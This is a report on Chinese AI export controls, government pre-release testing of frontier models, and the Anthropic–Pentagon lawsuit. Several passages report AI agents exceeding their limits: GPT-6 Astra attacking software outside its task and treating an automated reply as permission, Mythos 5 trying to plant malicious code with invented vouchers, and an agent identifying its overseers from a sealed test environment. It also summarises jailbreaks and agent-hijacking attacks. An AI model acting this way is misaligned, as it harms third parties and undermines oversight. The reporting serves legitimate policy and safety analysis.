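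Beijing's draft rules would treat putting a covered model on foreign servers as an export, but not using one through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had treated remote use of Fable 5 as an export. Each government's definition suits how its own developers usually reach foreign customers. Washington can restrict closed models by restricting access, while Beijing has more reason to focus on copies of the weights. The draft also exempts technology already public and offers simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source AI.

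The ministries took comments until 15 November, but one part of the announcement took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company must now register before it sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or lets a foreign entity take control of it. The last condition could cover a sale like that of Manus. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the list, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

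DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) says that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state television, reported the news on 22 October. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that companies can carry on with their commercial plans "as usual". Posts from such an account are a good guide to what officials want people to believe, but they are not legal notices.

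### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Open weights help Chinese developers reach the many foreign customers who do not want to send their data to a company in China, however well its models perform. A German bank might refuse to upload its records to DeepSeek but agree to run DeepSeek's model on its own servers. DeepSeek would not see the bank's data, though the bank would still have to worry about hidden flaws in the model.

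Publishing weights also saves computing power. Chinese developers have too few advanced chips to both train new models and serve every customer, partly because of American export controls. When other companies run the model, they supply the chips. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. A developer may earn less from each user this way, but it gains users it could not have served itself.

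After DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025, other start-ups saw that an open release could attract investors and researchers. Webster mentions this advantage, and the travel limits may have made it more valuable, since a company whose staff cannot travel freely needs other ways to attract recruits. Low prices also attract customers. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model cost less than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive across the seven.

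The Chinese government has its own reasons to welcome these releases. They put Chinese technology into foreign companies' daily work, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services and undercut expensive American products. Within China, they give businesses models that no foreign government can withdraw. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also asked for security and controllability in the same speech. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

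### Moves towards closed releases in 2026

By April 2026, Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time, and some observers wondered whether the government was behind the change. Webster attributes it to business strategy, because Beijing would probably have given Alibaba's competitors the same order. DeepSeek published V4 after Alibaba's decision, and Moonshot and Z.ai also went on publishing strong models. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can serve customers itself, so it needs other companies' chips less than a start-up does.

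The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes meetings between China's commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting overseas access to both closed and open models, though the limits might apply only to future ones. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools with the authorities, more advanced tools would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or within China.

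TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights after these talks, under a custom licence. By late October, Beijing had created a way to control open releases but was not known to have blocked one.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. The strongest models need expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to reach people over monitored networks. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials already worry about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to their country's software. Those officials might object to publishing a Chinese model with the same abilities, because foreign attackers could download it.

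### Safety promises and disclosures

Several Chinese developers have promised to manage severe risks. In May 2024 Zhipu signed international commitments at a summit in Seoul, including one to publish a framework that defines intolerable risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, made commitments through a domestic industry alliance, including one to test their models for dangers by attacking them. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The framework, which does not bind other companies, uses "red lines" for outcomes that developers must prevent and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

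Signatures are weak evidence of safety work, both in China and under the EU's code of practice. Better evidence would be a release document that states a danger threshold, reports test results against it and explains what the developer would do if a model crossed it. Moonshot's notes for Kimi K3 do contain one useful warning, though it leaves customers to manage the weakness it describes. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company says the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits.

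### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers two tests. It came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at this work, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

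The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded six and seven times. By a standard statistical calculation, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is therefore a better guide than the number of completed attacks.

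The assessment has other limits:

- The network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberate route for the attacker.
- The testers ran only a selection of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score therefore rests on ExploitBench alone.
- With their usual safeguards on, the American models would give ordinary customers less help than the scores imply.

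Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone planning a real attack, this brings it closer in usefulness to American models, whose public versions refuse more often.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the largest gaps in ability were in programming and cybersecurity. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models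 repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference.

| Test | Who controls the questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
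|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private, ARC Prize Foundation | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private, CAISI | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI combined such results using a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

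DeepSeek V4 did nearly as well as Opus 4.6 on the public tests but much worse on the private ones. Its developer may have tuned it to well-known tests, or its training data may have contained some of the answers. CAISI might also have chosen private tests that suit American models. CAISI says it fixed its list of tests in advance. That would rule out choosing tests after seeing the results, but the list could still be biased. The ARC-AGI-2 result, which shows a similar gap, is more helpful because a separate foundation wrote those puzzles.

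### Checking a rival government's tests

CAISI has reasons to find fault with Chinese models. President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate them, and its mandate includes promoting American AI. Lutnick introduced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support parts of the first claim, but the second is a policy conclusion that also depends on how a customer uses the model and whether an American supplier might be ordered to cut that customer off.

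What evaluators choose to measure can also reflect their interests. CAISI gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score", which is useful to someone worried about Chinese propaganda but would not reveal an American model's political slant. A Chinese institute testing American models might look for American political slant instead.

Open weights make many of these findings unusually easy to check. Anyone with enough hardware can download the same version of the model and repeat the public tests with the same settings. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score, which makes it less likely that a faulty setup caused the poor results on other tests. Private tests are harder to verify, so a second tester is valuable, preferably one from a country with less stake in the result. UK AISI's part in the Kimi K3 assessment helps somewhat, but Britain is a close American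 ally.

Findings that embarrass the tester's own government deserve extra weight. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than its American counterpart, although this undermined one of Lutnick's arguments for American AI.

### Instruments of the state or ordinary competitors

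The Manus order, the new registration system and the reported travel limits show that Beijing can stop Chinese developers from doing many things they might want to do. But the power to stop a release is not evidence that the government ordered the releases that took place, so it does not support some critics' view that the developers are instruments of their government. Few people would call Anthropic an instrument of the US government, even though that government made it withdraw a model.

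Chinese developers made different release decisions in 2026, which suggests that Beijing was not directing them. Alibaba closed its best model while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs, and each choice made commercial sense for the company. Direction from Beijing should have moved them together despite their different commercial positions. Companies have also acted against Beijing's wishes. Butterfly Effect moved abroad and sold itself to an American company, and China's internet firms wanted Nvidia's chips when officials wanted them to buy Chinese ones. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If this second-hand report is accurate, the regulator did not fully control either company.

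The opposite view, that Chinese developers are ordinary competitors whose aims happen to suit the state, explains the open releases better but understates the pressure on the companies. Anthropic publicly objected to the June order, and one of its customers sued. A Chinese developer that disagreed with the commerce ministry would be much less likely to say so, particularly if its founders needed permission to travel. Its silence is therefore even weaker evidence of agreement than an American company's. China's content rules also affect the models themselves, including the copies that foreigners download.

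The evidence best fits the view that Chinese developers are commercial companies that choose their own release strategies, within limits the government can tighten at short notice. A good test of this view would be a case where a developer withheld a model against its commercial interest without a known government order, or asked for a licence to publish and was refused.

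## Judging who gets to test a model before release

Once an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 is released, outsiders can test it without its developer's help. A closed model stays on the developer's own computers, so a government that wants to test it before release has to ask the developer for access. The developer decides how much access to give, though its home government may also try to limit who can test the model.

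### What a government tester needs

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two main reasons for having a state tester. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and only governments can run some national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. But a government tester depends on the developer for time to test, a version of the model without safeguards, technical detail and the freedom to publish.

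The time testers get before launch matters because developers can change a model's safeguards more easily then than afterwards. In April 2026 UK AISI's experts took only six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that got around its safeguards generally. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A developer may give testers several weeks because it would rather learn of a flaw from them than from an attacker, or it may refuse because waiting delays sales and gives a competitor time to launch first.

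Testers want a version of a model without safeguards because a refusal can look like inability. If the model declines to attack a computer network, the tester can't tell whether it could have succeeded. Developers also benefit from knowing what the model can do, but this is the version they would least want stolen, since a thief would not have to break any safeguards.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) illustrates the value of giving testers technical detail. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and learned how OpenAI had built it. The centre's experts later found two security flaws in the released product. They first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled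 the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Testers who knew less about the system might have missed the combined attack. Developers may still withhold such detail because it includes trade secrets and a government researcher may later work for a competitor.

Developers have reasons to want a say over whether test results are published, since a favourable public report is worth more to them than their own assurances, and an unfavourable one may put off customers or reveal something useful to attackers. The British government is also cautious about disclosure. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial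 and security sensitivities. Outsiders therefore often learn that a test took place only if the developer or the institute chooses to announce it.

### From Bletchley Park to Gemini 2.5 Pro

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers also agreed that governments should test their models before release. The agreement was not legally binding. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which a parliamentary committee found that some developers had not given the institute their models. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

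Some companies objected to separate tests in every country. Politico reported in April 2024 that Meta regarded the American institute, CAISI's predecessor, as its main contact. The objection has some merit because each test takes time from engineers who know the model well, and two institutes may ask for incompatible changes.

Joint testing partly met this objection. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share access and research, and exchange staff, according to UK AISI's list of publications. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the Sonnet results on 19 November, about four weeks after its launch, and the o1 results on 18 December, about two weeks after its launch.

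At a summit in Seoul a month after the first agreement, developers promised to take account of outside evaluations where appropriate. These included evaluations by independent testers, the companies' home governments and other bodies those governments consider appropriate. For an American company, this wording gives the US government a clearer role than the UK government.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests, and UK AISI received the model only after the release. Google had called the March version experimental, but the public could already use it. If developers could exempt widely used models by calling them experimental, they could avoid almost any promise about releases. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on disclosure than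 on British testing, which the Seoul text did not clearly require.

Google gave UK AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and signed a new research agreement with the institute in December 2025. The complaint may have influenced Google, but the company could have planned both steps anyway. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

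### The dispute of September 2026

UK AISI's access in 2026 varied from model to model.

| Model and launch date | Did UK AISI have it before launch? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No | A letter from the institute's director |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes | The same letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Not known | Politico's sources said Washington had asked for US testing first |
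| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Not known; tests were under way by 12 October | Narayan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Yes | OpenAI |

About a week after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, the press reported that the company had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, says Anthropic had never done this before. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model, which would mean that Anthropic had not singled out the British institute.

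On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the three models launched two days earlier.

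The date of the request is not public, so it may have come after Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. But the American official described US review as the policy for every new frontier model, which suggests Anthropic could have known about the policy earlier.

The dates for GPT-6 Astra are also incomplete. On 9 September, IT Pro quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that UK AISI had tested the model "only last week", before its public release. Taken literally, this means that at least some of the testing took place between 31 August, when the previous week began, and 3 September, when OpenAI began the release. UK AISI may have received the model earlier, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to have published the date.

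Britain tested OpenAI's newest model in the same week that it went without Anthropic's. Washington had asked for American testing first, and American agencies may already have finished testing GPT-6 Astra, so this does not show that OpenAI was more willing to defy Washington. It is not known whether OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Sol and Luna from Britain later that month, which would be more informative.

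Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that the company had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations after the June order, yet UK AISI could still test it in July. Two things had changed by September:

- In August CNBC reported that the government now had to approve the organisations on Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary.
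- Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's own tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations.

The second change would give Anthropic a safety reason to hold back the new model, but American policy is the more likely explanation. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States, and it could have offered UK AISI a test without internet access. Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to avoid another dispute, since it had lost two models for 18 days in June.

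On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access, so most of what is known about the reversal comes from the British side. NDTV Profit reports that he had lobbied for it and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

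Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days fits the time between the first report of the request and the first report of its withdrawal. The gap was 40 days counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and it may not have ended for that model, because neither Anthropic nor UK AISI has announced that the institute received it.

Narayan also said that UK AISI was now testing Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. This is weak evidence that the dispute was over, because Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also announced Argon 12 days earlier, with restricted access at first, so the testing may not have begun before launch. UK AISI's work on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, is better evidence. The institute now plans to test other companies' models on the same simulated network, according to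 The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Those tests should show which developers will supply a model without its usual safeguards.

Narayan did not promise that the access would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What a country loses without access

UK AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates frontier models, so a developer that excludes it loses some useful testing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one of the institute's studies. Researchers switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers and gave it a security task in a simulation to see whether it would attack software outside the task's scope. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.6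 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relied only on its own tests might have missed this behaviour, though OpenAI or CAISI might also have found it. The model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which UK AISI calls the study's main limitation.

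Excluding foreign institutes also leaves fewer independent checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the review under Executive Order 14409 because the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes a role for federally funded research centres that receive no money from the developers. That would help, but such centres still depend on the US government for their contracts, while a foreign institute has different interests.

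Suppose an American tester and a British tester each miss 30 per cent of serious flaws (an invented figure). If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss the same flaw 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they use the same methods and make the same mistakes, that figure stays at 30 per cent. The benefit of a second test is probably somewhere in between, because the American and British institutes have shared research since 2024.

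The loss to allied defence depends mainly on how long the exclusion lasts. In May 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). At that rate, the length grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and almost sixfold in a year. British defenders would be slightly out of date if they waited a month for American agencies to finish, but after a year's exclusion they would be planning for much weaker attackers than they faced.

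Advice to the public depends partly on the same access. After the tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably obsolete. It told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to rehearse their response to an attack, TRT Haber reports. A senior official there said that only the urgency of this advice was new. So Britain could have given much of it without the tests, but with less evidence that it was urgent.

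### The case for American review first

The White House has a reasonable argument for its request. If a new model can find flaws in the software that American hospitals and power companies use, giving it to more organisations makes a leak more likely. Waiting until American agencies have fixed their own systems reduces the damage a leak could do in the United States. A short delay does an ally little harm. A government that has never seen the model also can't judge how dangerous it would be to share.

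UK AISI's tests give some support to the worry about leaks. In July 2026 it ran 122 cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the tests, and 17 of these actions involved Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and the institute found no real harm.

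Earlier in the year, an agent inside one of UK AISI's sealed test environments identified the organisation running it and one of the operators. The institute tightened its security by October and acknowledged that work remained. But Anthropic and OpenAI had similar failures in their own tests, so these incidents support stricter containment everywhere more than they support excluding foreign testers.

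The argument about duplicated work is weaker. American and British testers can divide the work, as they did in 2024. OpenAI also learned useful things from both institutes, so some of the apparent duplication may have been worthwhile.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models that affect national security. By this reasoning, the government with legal authority over the company has a strong claim to see dangerous abilities first. But the article also criticises the White House for improvising without a specific legal power or a clear threshold. It describes an earlier request, in April, that Anthropic stop adding organisations to its Mythos programme. Officials reportedly feared that the model would reach the wrong hands, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as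 the government. A restriction justified on security grounds may therefore also protect the government's own access to the model.

A fixed deadline would address most of the American concern. For example, the US government could have exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, then give allied testers access unless US officials gave a specific reason not to. British officials would lose a month at most, and they would know when to expect the model.

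Some British politicians want a legal right to test instead. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that UK AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister confirmed that the institute had tested the model but did not say whether it had found such flaws. A law could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, which would help if a developer was merely reluctant to share its model. But if the US government forbade sharing it, the expected-loss rule suggests that the company would delay its British launch rather than break American law.

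### Reading a claim that a government tested a model

Companies like to mention government testing when they launch a model. Five questions help readers judge such a claim. The answers for UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how incomplete the record can be, even in a well-documented case.

| Question | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Which body tested it? | UK AISI |
| Which version did it test? | One without the cyber classifiers that protect the public version |
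| How long did it have before release? | Not public |
| What did it publish? | The simulated attacks on 28 September and the company network test on 1 December |
| What changed as a result? | No change that OpenAI has publicly credited to these tests |

"The government" can mean a civilian institute that publishes its findings or an intelligence agency that does not. Testing a model also doesn't mean approving it. UK AISI can't stop a release, so a model may have gone on sale with flaws the institute had reported.

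The version tested matters because developers keep improving a model during and after testing. UK AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a newer one a month later. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, thezvi notes that the gap between the two versions was substantial. A reader who relied on the April results would have underestimated the model Anthropic's partners were using by May.

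A short test can make a capable model look weak. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run on the simulated company network took 42.6 hours. With a 24-hour limit, most of its runs would have failed. Press reports can also favour the most striking figure. Several gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, although its median run took about three times as long.

The publication date shows who could have used the findings. UK AISI published its simulation study 25 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, too late to help customers decide whether to adopt the model at launch. OpenAI may have received the findings earlier. There may also be an innocent reason for a long delay, such as giving a company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it.

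In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, attributing the decision to its own internal tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* discusses the cancellation alongside UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, so readers could easily credit the government tester with the company's decision. A claim that government testing improved a model is more convincing if the developer names the flaw the testers found, describes the fix and lets the same testers check it before launch.

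## Judging a developer's response to military demands

Government testers want to know what a model can do, but a military customer may also want the developer to lift its restrictions on how the model is used. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic kept two of them, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. Because the dispute went to court, the public can read emails, contract terms and sworn statements that both sides would normally keep private.

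### The contract and the two limits

The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

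In autumn 2025 the US defence department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

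Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

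Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. The formal designations, under two different laws, followed on 3 March.

This case fits Krasner's finding that a government is weaker when it needs a company to act. The government could stop buying Claude, but doing so did not give it access to Claude without the limits. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether that would have worked.

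Anthropic's motive is unusually well documented. Amodei gave the same safety reasons in private emails as in public, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, which a company bargaining for a higher price would be less likely to do. The refusal may also have pleased some of Anthropic's staff and customers, but conviction, one of the exceptions to the expected-loss rule, explains the refusal better than any commercial interest on record.

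### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to a designation under one of the two laws go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin heard the challenges to the other designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors in California.

Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, because it gave more weight to the military's needs during a war than to one company's financial losses. The judges said they were not yet deciding whether the designation was legal, but the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

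| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sensitive defence systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchases of technology |
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic's limits count as a risk? | No | Yes, whatever the company's motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
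| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| What happened to the measures? | Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | The ban on Claude in Defense Department work stands |

The reported split is therefore real, but it comes partly from the wording of the laws. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority applied this word to Anthropic's training, which had built restrictions into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The majority also saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but considered them irrelevant.

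The judges disagreed more directly about the government's reasons. Lin relied heavily on dates. The government's whole case against Anthropic was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Department rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

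The government answered that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the refusal was the reason for the designation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

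The courts also read the same incidents differently. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The majority thought this left the department unsure whether the model would perform. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem.

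The technical case against Anthropic narrowed as the lawsuits went on. Michael first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model after delivery, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped the shutdown claim. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered versions later. The same is true of every AI developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

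Most buyers would drop a supplier that rejected a term they considered essential, so a refusal to buy Claude for military systems does not imply a hidden motive. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to explain this way. Lin's evidence of punishment is strongest for that ban and for Trump's order to every agency, but she also found the designation itself retaliatory, so the two rulings cannot be fully reconciled.

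Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

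### Similar words in other companies' terms

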